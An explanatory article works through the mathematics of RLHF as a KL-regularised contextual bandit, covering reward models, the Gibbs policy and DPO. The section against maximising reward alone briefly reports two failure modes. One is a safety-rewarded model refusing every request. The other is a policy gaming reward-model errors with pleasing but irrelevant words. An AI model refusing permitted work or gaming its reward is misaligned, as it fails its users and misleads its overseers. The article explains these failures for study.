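# RLHF as a contextual bandit with a reverse-KL penalty

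## RLHF and the mathematics it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare the model's responses, and a second model learns from these comparisons to score responses. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Developers have used RLHF for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, among others. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

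Theorists usually study a simplified version of RLHF called the reverse-KL regularised contextual bandit. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe it as a standard mathematical formulation of RLHF. The language model receives a prompt and produces one complete response, which earns a reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. The mathematics is mostly averages and logarithms.

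### One prompt through the pipeline

The usual procedure has three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models, and their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, is the best-known account of the steps. One of their sample prompts is for a short story about a bear who visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home.

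The first step is supervised fine-tuning. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of internet text, so it might well continue the request instead of fulfilling it. A contractor therefore writes a suitable story by hand, and training raises the probability the model assigns to similar text. Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 13,000 prompts.

The result is a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model itself, and π(a|x) denotes the probability that it produces response a given prompt x. A response is the complete text, which the model writes one token at a time, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The supervised model is the reference policy, π0, and later serves as a fixed point of comparison.

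In the second step, the supervised model writes several bear stories and a contractor ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts and used these rankings to train a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They built it from the supervised model by removing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and training the rest to output a score.

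The third step trains the policy, which starts as a copy of the supervised model. The policy writes a new bear story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards the kinds of story that score well. Nobody reads the new story, and the 31,000 prompts for this step carried no human labels. The training procedure subtracts a penalty from each score that depends on how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π0. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains more fully that the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and that without the penalty the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

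### From comparisons to rewards

A ranking does not contain any scores, so the second step needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r(x,a), which nobody observes, and that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

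The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. If one bear story has a reward of 1.200 and another 0.795, the gap is 0.405. Since e^(−0.405) is about 0.667, the first story wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.667), or 60%. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, correspond to a gap of log 1.5, which is 0.405.

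A probabilistic model of choice suits the data, because Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. However, Bradley-Terry treats this disagreement as chance. If half the contractors reliably liked sad endings and the other half disliked them, the model would assign nearly equal rewards to a story with a sad ending and a similar story without one.

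Fitting the reward model means choosing the estimate r̂ that makes the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose 100 people compare the two stories and 60 choose the first. For an estimated gap g, the log-likelihood of that outcome is

60 · log σ(g) + 40 · log(1 − σ(g)).

This comes to −69.3 at g = 0, −71.3 at g = 1, and −67.3 at g = 0.405, which is its maximum. The fitted gap reproduces the 60% in the data. If all 100 people had chosen the first story, the likelihood would keep rising as g grew, and no finite gap would be best. Xiong and colleagues exclude this case by bounding the size of the reward model's parameters. In practice, a neural network supplies r̂ for every prompt and response, and training minimises the average of −log σ( r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser) ) over all recorded pairs, which is the same calculation with the sign reversed.

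Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to both rewards makes them 11.200 and 10.795, but the gap is still 0.405 and the preference is still 60%. The constant can differ between prompts, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. The data therefore can't be used to determine whether a good bear story deserves a higher reward than a good recipe. Ouyang and colleagues resolved part of this ambiguity by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

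The Bradley-Terry assumption still restricts which preferences are possible. If people prefer story a to b with probability 60%, and b to c with probability 60%, the two reward gaps add up to 0.811, so under Bradley-Terry they must prefer a to c with probability 69%. The assumption also rules out cycles, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) analyses both Bradley-Terry and a more general preference model, which allows any probability for each pair as long as the probabilities of the two orderings sum to one.

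### Measuring the distance from the starting model

The penalty requires a measure of how much two policies differ. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

with the sum running over all outcomes a. It is the average of the log-ratio log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It equals zero when the distributions are identical, is positive otherwise, and has no upper limit.

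Because the average uses the first distribution, the order matters. Suppose that only two bear stories are possible. The reference policy π0 gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy π gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(π‖π0) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368,

KL(π0‖π) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511.

Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence is not symmetric, so KL(π‖π0) and KL(π0‖π) can differ. In RLHF, the first is called the reverse KL and the second the forward KL. The standard penalty is the reverse KL, and this choice affects which responses the trained model keeps.

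Reverse KL is infinite if π can produce a response that has zero probability under π0. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that π0 gives every response nonzero probability. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, but the same definition applies. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over tokens. The per-token penalties that Ouyang and colleagues applied therefore add up to the log-ratio for the whole response.

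### Contextual bandits

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also receives some information before each choice. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied the idea to Yahoo's front page. The context is the information the site has about a visitor, the action is the one article it shows her, and the reward is 1 if she clicks and 0 if she does not.

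The site never learns whether she would have clicked on a different article, so it has to balance showing articles that have done well so far against trying ones whose appeal is still uncertain. In the simplest version, the choice of article does not affect who visits next, which removes one difficulty of general reinforcement learning.

Regret measures the reward lost by not knowing the best action from the start. If one article has a 5% chance of a click from a certain kind of reader and another has 3%, showing the second to 1,000 such readers loses 20 clicks in expectation. For contextual problems, the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures regret against the best policy, meaning the best mapping from contexts to actions, rather than the best single action. A site that shows everyone its most popular article may do as well as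 any single article could, but still get far fewer clicks than a policy that shows gadget news to teenagers and pension news to their parents.

RLHF has the same structure, with the prompt as the context and the complete response as the action. Ouyang and colleagues call their training set-up a bandit environment: it presents a prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The number of actions is much larger, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can try them all, and a reward model has to generalize from people's feedback on a few responses to the rest. The feedback may also be a comparison, where a person chooses between two responses, rather than a direct rating, where a person scores one. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) treats both.

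### The objective, and what it takes to learn it

The quantity that RLHF theory assigns to a policy is its regularised value:

J(π) = E[ r(x,a) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x) ) ].

E stands for an average. The first term averages over prompts x, drawn from a fixed distribution d0, and responses a, drawn from the policy π. The second term averages over prompts alone, because the KL divergence already averages over responses. The notation π(·|x) means the whole distribution over responses to x. r is the true reward, and π0 is the reference policy. The penalty weight β is a positive number that sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of KL divergence from π0.

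The two bear stories show what β does. Let their rewards be 1.200 and 0.795 as before. The reference policy, at 50-50, has an average reward of 0.998 and no penalty. The trained policy, at 90-10, has an average reward of 1.160, a gain of 0.162, at a KL divergence of 0.368. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.037, so the trained policy has the higher J. With β = 1 the penalty is 0.368, more than twice the gain, so the reference policy has the higher J. The constant that comparisons cannot determine raises the value of all policies equally when it is added to every reward for a prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy stays the same.

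Notation for the penalty weight varies between papers. Ouyang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues write it as β, while Xiong and colleagues write it as η. Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also use η, but they multiply the KL term by 1/η, so their η is 1/β. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this conversion explicitly for the bandit literature. A penalty weight of 0.1 is therefore η = 0.1 in Xiong and colleagues' notation but η = 10 in Zhao and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues', so a large η can mean either a strong penalty or a weak one, depending on the paper.

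If r is known, finding the policy with the highest J is a planning problem. It may take a lot of computation, but it requires no further human feedback, and the solution, called the Gibbs policy, has an explicit formula. Learning is the harder problem, where r is unknown and the only evidence about it is people's judgements of particular responses. Zhao and colleagues separate the two problems by assuming a planning oracle, an idealised procedure that returns the best policy for any reward function it is given. The third step of the pipeline is planning in this sense, with the estimate r̂ in place of r. A trained model can therefore fall short because the optimisation was imperfect or because r̂ was wrong. Assuming the oracle rules out imperfect optimisation, so the remaining question is how much feedback is needed to keep the shortfall from errors in r̂ small.

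A learner's success can be measured by its regularised regret or its sample complexity. Both use the regularised gap, which is J of the best policy minus J of the learned one, with the true reward in both. Wang and colleagues sum this gap over all the rounds in which the learner acts to get the regularised regret, so every poor policy used along the way adds to the total. Sample complexity ignores how poor the earlier policies were and counts the feedback samples needed before the gap falls below some target ε. Its most important property is how fast it grows as ε shrinks. Halving ε doubles the number of judgements that people must supply if the growth is like 1/ε, and quadruples it if the growth is like 1/ε².

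## Why RLHF is written as a contextual bandit with a KL penalty

The bandit formulation and the KL penalty need separate justifications. Treating a whole reply as one action simplifies the mathematics and, for a single reply, doesn't change the best policy. The penalty changes the best policy a great deal, so its justification depends on what people want from a language model and how much they trust the reward.

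### Treating a reply as one action

A language model writes one token at a time, so reinforcement learning would normally treat writing a reply as a series of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In most problems of this kind, the next state also depends on chance. For example, a robot arm that pushes a cup may or may not tip it over. When a model writes a reply, the next state is always the current text plus the chosen token. For this reason, *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), a paper on networks that generate melodies and molecules, omits the usual transition probabilities from its equations.

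The reward also arrives only once. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model that scored only complete summaries. Because the steps between the prompt and the score are predictable, the whole response can be treated as one action, which gives the problem the structure of a contextual bandit.

A single score at the end is convenient but not essential. Jaques and colleagues gave some rewards partway through a melody, including −100 each time the network repeated a note excessively. The finished melody determines every intermediate state, so one can sum these rewards into a single r(x,a). The bandit description stops applying only when text the model didn't write enters partway through, such as a user's answer or a tool's output in multi-turn training.

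The penalty has to survive the change of description too. Write a_t for the t-th token and a_<t for the tokens before it. The log-ratio for a response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

log( π(a|x) / π0(a|x) ) = Σ_t log( π(a_t|x,a_<t) / π0(a_t|x,a_<t) ).

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over complete responses. For each term on the right, first hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the next one, which gives a KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Then average over the earlier tokens:

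KL( π(·|x) ‖ π0(·|x) ) = Σ_t E_{a_<t ∼ π} [ KL( π(·|x,a_<t) ‖ π0(·|x,a_<t) ) ].

This identity is the chain rule for KL divergence. Suppose a response has two tokens, each with two options, and π0 gives every option a probability of 0.5. The trained policy chooses its first token with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. It chooses the second with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 after the likelier first token, and 0.5 and 0.5 after the other. The first token contributes 0.37 to the KL divergence. The second contributes 0.19 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.17, so the total is 0.54. The four complete responses have probabilities 0.72, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05 under the trained policy and 0.25 each under π0, and the KL divergence between these two distributions is also 0.54.

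The token-level and response-level objectives therefore agree, provided that every token counts equally. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount to later tokens, so their work meets this condition. Jaques and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5 for melodies, which gives a note ten steps ahead about a thousandth of the weight of the current one. Their training objective therefore differed somewhat from the whole-melody objective they wrote down. Even without a discount, PPO updates the policy token by token, which the bandit formulation allows because it specifies only what training should maximise.

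### Where the penalty came from

The penalty comes from KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues brought it to sequence generation. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, and 63% of the notes it produced fell in excessively repeated stretches. They then based a reward on textbook rules of melodic composition. They knew the rules were incomplete, so they wanted the network to keep its variety and what it had learned from real songs.

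Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the original network. Multiplying it by c gives J, with c in place of β. The two variants that did best on the rules almost eliminated the repeated notes. A network trained on the rules alone ended up choosing notes that were, on average, no more likely under the original network than random ones.

Their second experiment, on molecules, had more mixed results. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but an index of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the network tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues explain that such molecules scored well on other parts of the reward and that the original network already gave carbon a high probability. This kind of penalty preserves the reference policy's tendencies, even when they are unhelpful.

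Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 using this penalty and a reward learned from human comparisons. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It encourages variety, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In some tasks it was also part of the task definition, because people judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two reasons, while Ouyang and colleagues mention only over-optimisation of the reward model.

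A little algebra shows how one term can serve both variety and caution. Entropy, H(π) = −E[ log π(a|x) ], measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. For each prompt,

−β · KL(π‖π0) = β · H(π) + β · E[ log π0(a|x) ],

where both averages are over responses drawn from π. The first part pays the policy for variety, and the second pays it for writing text that the reference model considers likely.

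Ziegler and colleagues trained a model with only the entropy bonus from the KL penalty, and it produced strings of disconnected words much like those from a model with no penalty. Jaques and colleagues used only the likelihood part, for which the best policy is deterministic. Listeners rated the resulting melodies about as highly as those from one of the full KL methods. However, the researchers restored variety by sampling each note with probability proportional to its exponentiated learned value, so the result doesn't show that the entropy part is unnecessary.

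The four papers used these penalty weights:

| Work | Task | Penalty weight β |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Melodies | 0.5 |
| Jaques and colleagues | Molecules | 2.85 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of news articles | 0.1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.03 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.05 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Following instructions | 0.02 |

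These values of β mean little without the scale of the reward, since doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to variance 1 under the starting model. In the two later papers, the reward was in log-odds. With β = 0.02, each nat (the unit of KL divergence when it is computed with natural logarithms) adds 0.02 to the penalty, so a reward gain of 1 offsets an increase of 50 nats.

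That restraint made a difference, although it sounds weak. When Ouyang and colleagues varied β, human ratings of the output were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. This is the most direct evidence in these papers that a penalty improves the output people see, not just its reward model score.

RLHF also made InstructGPT worse at some standard language benchmarks. In a test on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not repair this. The penalty is an average over the prompts used in RLHF, so it doesn't directly limit how the model changes on other text. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the updates did repair the damage, so the objective for the final InstructGPT models included an extra term for predicting pre-training text, which the bandit formulation leaves out.

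### The case against maximising reward alone

When β is zero, the objective is just the expected reward, which is a weighted average of the rewards of individual responses. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the best policy always gives the response with the highest reward, or chooses among responses tied for the highest. With the two bear stories, a policy that maximises reward writes the first one every time, even though 40% of people prefer the second.

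Xiong and colleagues argue that a generative model should produce varied outputs and stay faithful to the data it learned from. They point out that a model that maximises a reward for safety tends to refuse every request. They add that errors in the reward model make the problem worse, because a policy can get reward by repeating pleasing but irrelevant words.

A better reward could penalise refusals and padding. It could also keep the policy faithful to π0, since log π0 scores individual responses and can be added to the reward. But it could not favour variety if it scored each response separately, because a mixture of responses never has a higher expected reward than the best response in it. Variety has to come from a term that depends on the policy's whole distribution, such as the entropy in the KL penalty.

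Xiong and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example in which responses are points on a plane. Their reference policy is a mixture of several Gaussian clusters, chosen to represent the complexity of real data. The reward is the horizontal coordinate, so people always prefer points further to the right. They plot the best policy for several values of β.

The best policy multiplies the reference density at each point by exp(r/β) and rescales the result. A round cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5 keeps its shape but moves right by 0.25/β, which is 0.25 units at β = 1 and 25 units at β = 0.01. Probability also shifts between clusters. If two equal clusters have centres two units apart horizontally, the right-hand one becomes about 7 times as heavy as the other at β = 1, and about 500 million times as heavy at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability ends up in one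 cluster, which moves right without limit, far from the original data. At β = 0 there is no best policy, because there is always a point further right with a higher reward.

The runaway happens partly because the reward has no upper bound. Xiong and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1 in their theorems, which rules it out. The collapse onto a few responses can happen even with a bounded reward, as the bear stories show.

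Many other terms would also preserve variety, but *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a reason to prefer the KL penalty. It treats the reference policy as a prior belief about which text to produce and the reward as evidence about which text is good. Approximating the updated belief with variational inference, a technique for fitting one distribution to another, leads to the KL-regularised objective. A smaller β corresponds to stronger evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's complete trajectories. The argument explains where the formula could come from, but it is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that the reward divided by β should count as a log-likelihood.

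### A penalty, a limit or a trust region

Instead of charging for distance, a developer could set a maximum. The problem would then be to find the highest expected reward among policies whose average KL divergence from π0 is at most some limit κ. Lagrange's method for constrained problems replaces the limit with a price λ and maximises

E[ r(x,a) ] − λ · ( E[ KL(π‖π0) ] − κ ).

Since κ is a constant, this is J with β = λ. Because expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and KL divergence is convex, any limit that restrains the policy gives the same solution as some penalty weight. Conversely, the best policy for a given weight is also the best one under a limit equal to its own KL divergence.

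The bear stories show how β corresponds to a limit on KL divergence. With a 50-50 reference and a limit of 0.368 nats, the best policy gives the better story a probability p of 0.9. Raising p slightly from there would increase reward at a rate of 0.405, the gap between the two rewards, and KL divergence at a rate of log(p/(1−p)), which is 2.197 when p = 0.9. Reward would therefore rise at a rate of 0.405/2.197, or about 0.185, per extra nat. If β is 0.185, the penalty exactly cancels this gain, so the best policy under the penalty also has p = 0.9.

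A limit and a penalty have different effects when the rewards change. If the gap between the stories doubles, the limit keeps the odds at 9 to 1, but a penalty with β = 0.185 lets them rise to 81 to 1. If the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size, the limit still permits 9 to 1, but the penalised policy gives the better story a probability of only 55%. That weaker preference is an advantage when rewards are estimates, because a gap of 0.04 may well be noise.

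In practice researchers have mixed the two. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks they set a target distance of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. They adjusted β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the policy was too far away and lowering it when the policy was too close. A simpler method is to stop training when the KL divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often have little effect compared with this kind of early stopping.

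Trust-region methods measure distance from the policy at the previous update instead of from a fixed reference. Jaques and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm, Ψ-learning, that did this and still solved the original problem of maximising reward alone. In the bear stories example with β = 0.185, the first full update moves the odds from even to 9 to 1, and further training with a fixed reference leaves them there. If the reference instead moves to the new policy after each update, the next two updates each multiply the odds by 9 again, giving 81 to 1 and then 729 to 1, and the policy approaches one that always writes the first story.

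After k full updates, the moving reference gives the same policy as a fixed one with a penalty weight of β/k. The weight in a trust region therefore affects how fast the policy changes, while the weight in J affects the final policy. A developer who runs RLHF in rounds, using each finished model as the reference for the next, also moves the reference.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that in RLHF with PPO, the PPO objective already restrains each update, separately from the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues set PPO's clip ratio to 0.2, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% from its value under the policy that generated the current batch. Clipping makes training steadier, but it would not by itself keep the model near the supervised one over thousands of updates.

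### What the formulation takes for granted

J contains a single, fixed true reward, but Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions to labellers during the project. They asked contractors to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The best policy under one set of instructions may not be the best under the other.

Different people can also have different rewards, but Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models generalized fairly well across their contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. These contractors had all passed the same screening test, so the result is weaker evidence about the general public.

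The formulation also draws each prompt independently from the fixed distribution d0. Training more or less satisfies this, because the software picks prompts at random from a list. However, many of the InstructGPT prompts came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models, and what those models could do presumably influenced what the customers asked. After deployment, prompts depend more obviously on the model's earlier answers, since a user who gets a poor answer often asks again in different words.

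Xiong and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, assume an exact planning oracle. Ziegler and colleagues had tested how close PPO comes to one, using a model with 124 million parameters and a known reward from a classifier of Amazon reviews. They estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and giving more weight to those with high rewards. After 2 million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate was computationally feasible only at small KL divergences, so the experiment doesn't show how close PPO comes when the policy moves further from the original model.

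## The policy that maximises the objective

The policy with the highest J is the Gibbs policy, which reweights the reference policy by exp(r/β). The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and also shows exactly how much lower J is for any other policy.

### Deriving the formula

Consider a single prompt x. If the policy can set its probabilities for each prompt freely, maximising J means maximising the value of each prompt separately. That value is

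J_x(π) = Σ_a π(a|x) · [ r(x,a) − β · log( π(a|x) / π0(a|x) ) ].

Any number r equals β · log exp(r/β), so the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J_x(π) = −β · Σ_a π(a|x) · log( π(a|x) / ( π0(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) ) ).

The sum looks like a KL divergence, but the denominators don't add up to one, so they are not a probability distribution. Their total is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_a π0(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β),

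and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the Gibbs policy:

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x).

The denominator inside the logarithm is therefore Z(x) · π*(a|x). Z(x) is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum:

J_x(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ).

Only the last term depends on π. Because log t ≤ t − 1, we have −KL(P‖Q) = Σ P · log(Q/P) ≤ Σ P · (Q/P − 1) ≤ 0, so KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique best policy is therefore π*, and its value is β · log Z(x). Wang and colleagues state both facts in one lemma.

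Averaging over prompts gives the regularised gap of any policy:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ) ].

This equality holds whatever method produced π. Its KL divergence measures how far π is from the best policy, while the one in the penalty measures how far π is from the reference policy. The later proofs that the penalty reduces the amount of feedback needed also start from this identity.

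The same gap in the objective corresponds to a larger KL divergence from π* when β is smaller. A gap of 0.01 puts the policy 0.01 nats from π* when β = 1, but 0.5 nats away when β = 0.02. With a small β, a policy can therefore score almost as well as π* while its probabilities are noticeably different.

The same algebra works for any reward function. If a developer perfectly optimises the objective with an estimate r̂ in place of the true reward, the result is the Gibbs policy for r̂. Under the true reward, this policy's objective value falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy for the true reward.

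### Three stories

Suppose the model can write only three bear stories: a dull one, a decent one and an excellent one. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the stories' rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, the values of r/β are 1, 3 and 5, and their exponentials are 2.7, 20.1 and 148.4. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 1.90, 5.02 and 7.42, which add up to Z = 14.34. Dividing each by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, which are 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52.

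| Penalty weight β | Dull | Decent | Excellent | Average reward | KL from π0 | Value J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.340 | 0 | 0.340 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.401 | 0.03 | 0.369 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.754 | 1.11 | 0.533 |
| 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 2.98 | 0.850 |

We can check the identity on the example. With β = 0.2, a policy that always writes the excellent story has a reward of 1 and a KL divergence of log(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats, so its value is 0.401, which is 0.132 below the best value. Its KL divergence from π* is log(1/0.517), or 0.66 nats, and multiplying this by β also gives 0.132. Leaving the model unchanged is worse, with a gap of 0.193.

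The decent story's probability rises as β falls from 1 to 0.2, then drops almost to zero by β = 0.05. Dividing the Gibbs formula by π0 shows that a response becomes more likely than under π0 only if its reward exceeds β · log Z(x), listed in the last column. This threshold is a kind of average reward that gives more weight to high rewards as β shrinks. The decent story's reward of 0.6 is above the threshold at β = 0.2 (0.533) but below it at β = 0.05 (0.850).

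### Properties of the best policy

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = π0(a|x) / π0(b|x) · exp( (r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β ).

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their relative odds are the same as under the reference model. If the reference model writes one version of a story nine times as often as an equally good version, the optimal policy does too. People's indifference between the two versions doesn't make the less common one relatively more likely, which matters for the loss of diversity in trained models.

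Because these odds depend only on reward differences, the constant that comparisons cannot determine has no effect on the policy.

The best policy is random whenever the reference policy can produce more than one response, provided the rewards are finite. Multiplying a probability by an exponential keeps it positive if it was positive and zero if it was zero, so π* can produce exactly the responses that π0 can. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Gibbs policy computed from a bounded reward estimate therefore never incurs an infinite penalty.

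A language model normally gives every text some probability, so this limit rarely applies exactly, but a very low starting probability can still keep a response rare. With β = 0.02, the weight used for InstructGPT, an extra reward of 1 multiplies a response's odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. A response that starts out a billion times less likely than an ordinary one would then end up far more likely, but one that starts out 10^40 times less likely would still be extremely rare, even with the same extra reward.

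As β grows, the exponentials approach 1 and π* approaches π0. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability moves to the response with the highest reward among those that π0 can produce. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in the same proportions as under π0.

### The Bayesian reading

The Gibbs formula makes the Bayesian argument for the penalty concrete because it has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. Here π0 is the prior and exp(r/β) is the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* defines the evidence as an event called optimality, whose probability given a response is the exponentiated reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so the paper assumes that rewards are never positive. This assumption loses no generality when rewards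 are bounded, because subtracting the highest reward for the prompt from every reward doesn't change the policy.

In the story example with β = 0.2, this subtraction gives likelihoods of 0.018 for a dull story, 0.135 for a decent one and 1 for an excellent one. If an editor accepted stories from the reference model with these probabilities, 13% of the accepted stories would be dull, 35% decent and 52% excellent. The best policy writes stories in these same proportions.

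The likelihood is sometimes an actual probability. In the paper's example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy is then the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A reward fitted to human comparisons has no such interpretation, because it comes from the odds that one response beats another and is divided by a β that the developer chooses.

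The Bayesian reading separates the choice of target distribution from the method of approximating it, which reinforcement learning tends to merge. A trained model can go wrong because the target is wrong or because the approximation is poor. The separation also makes other methods easier to see. One could approximate the same target by filtering the original model's output instead of retraining it. One could also choose a target that gives zero probability to any text with a banned word and leaves the relative odds of all other texts unchanged.

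The paper goes further and argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Its evidence is that maximising reward without a penalty leads to degenerate text, while a method that minimises a different divergence from a target distribution does about as well as RLHF. This is a good argument for thinking about target distributions, but it doesn't change the mathematics, since maximising J and minimising KL(π‖π*) are the same problem. *Agentic Monte Carlo* points out that this equivalence was already known in research on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem.

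The Bayesian reading also does not describe uncertainty about the reward. The calculation takes all three rewards as known, so a probability of 0.52 for the excellent story is not a 52% belief that it is the best one. Any error in r̂ enters the update as if it were evidence.

The paper acknowledges that the reading offers little help in choosing β either, and that it can't explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. Close to π0, the Gibbs policies for different values of β follow the same pattern, but a training run at a fixed β need not pass through them. The equivalence applies to the end point of training, so *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes training as approaching Bayesian inference only as it converges.

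### From the policy back to the reward

The Gibbs formula turns a reward into a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the policy back into a reward:

r(x,a) = β · log( π*(a|x) / π0(a|x) ) + β · log Z(x).

For the excellent story at β = 0.2, the first term is 0.2 · log(0.517/0.05), or 0.467, and the second is 0.533. They add up to the original reward of 1. For the dull story, the first term is −0.333, and adding 0.533 gives 0.2. The two rewards differ by 0.8, which one can calculate from the first terms without knowing Z.

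The Bradley-Terry model needs only such differences. Substituting the formula into it gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ( β · log( π*(a|x) / π0(a|x) ) − β · log( π*(b|x) / π0(b|x) ) ).

Rafailov and colleagues based direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this equation. They put a trainable policy π in place of π* and choose the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. For a prompt x with a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss to minimise is

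−log σ( β · log( π(w|x) / π0(w|x) ) − β · log( π(l|x) / π0(l|x) ) ),

averaged over all recorded pairs. This is the reward model's loss from the standard pipeline, with β · log(π/π0), the policy's implicit reward, in place of r̂. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It only needs the probabilities of two known texts under two models, which are easy to compute.

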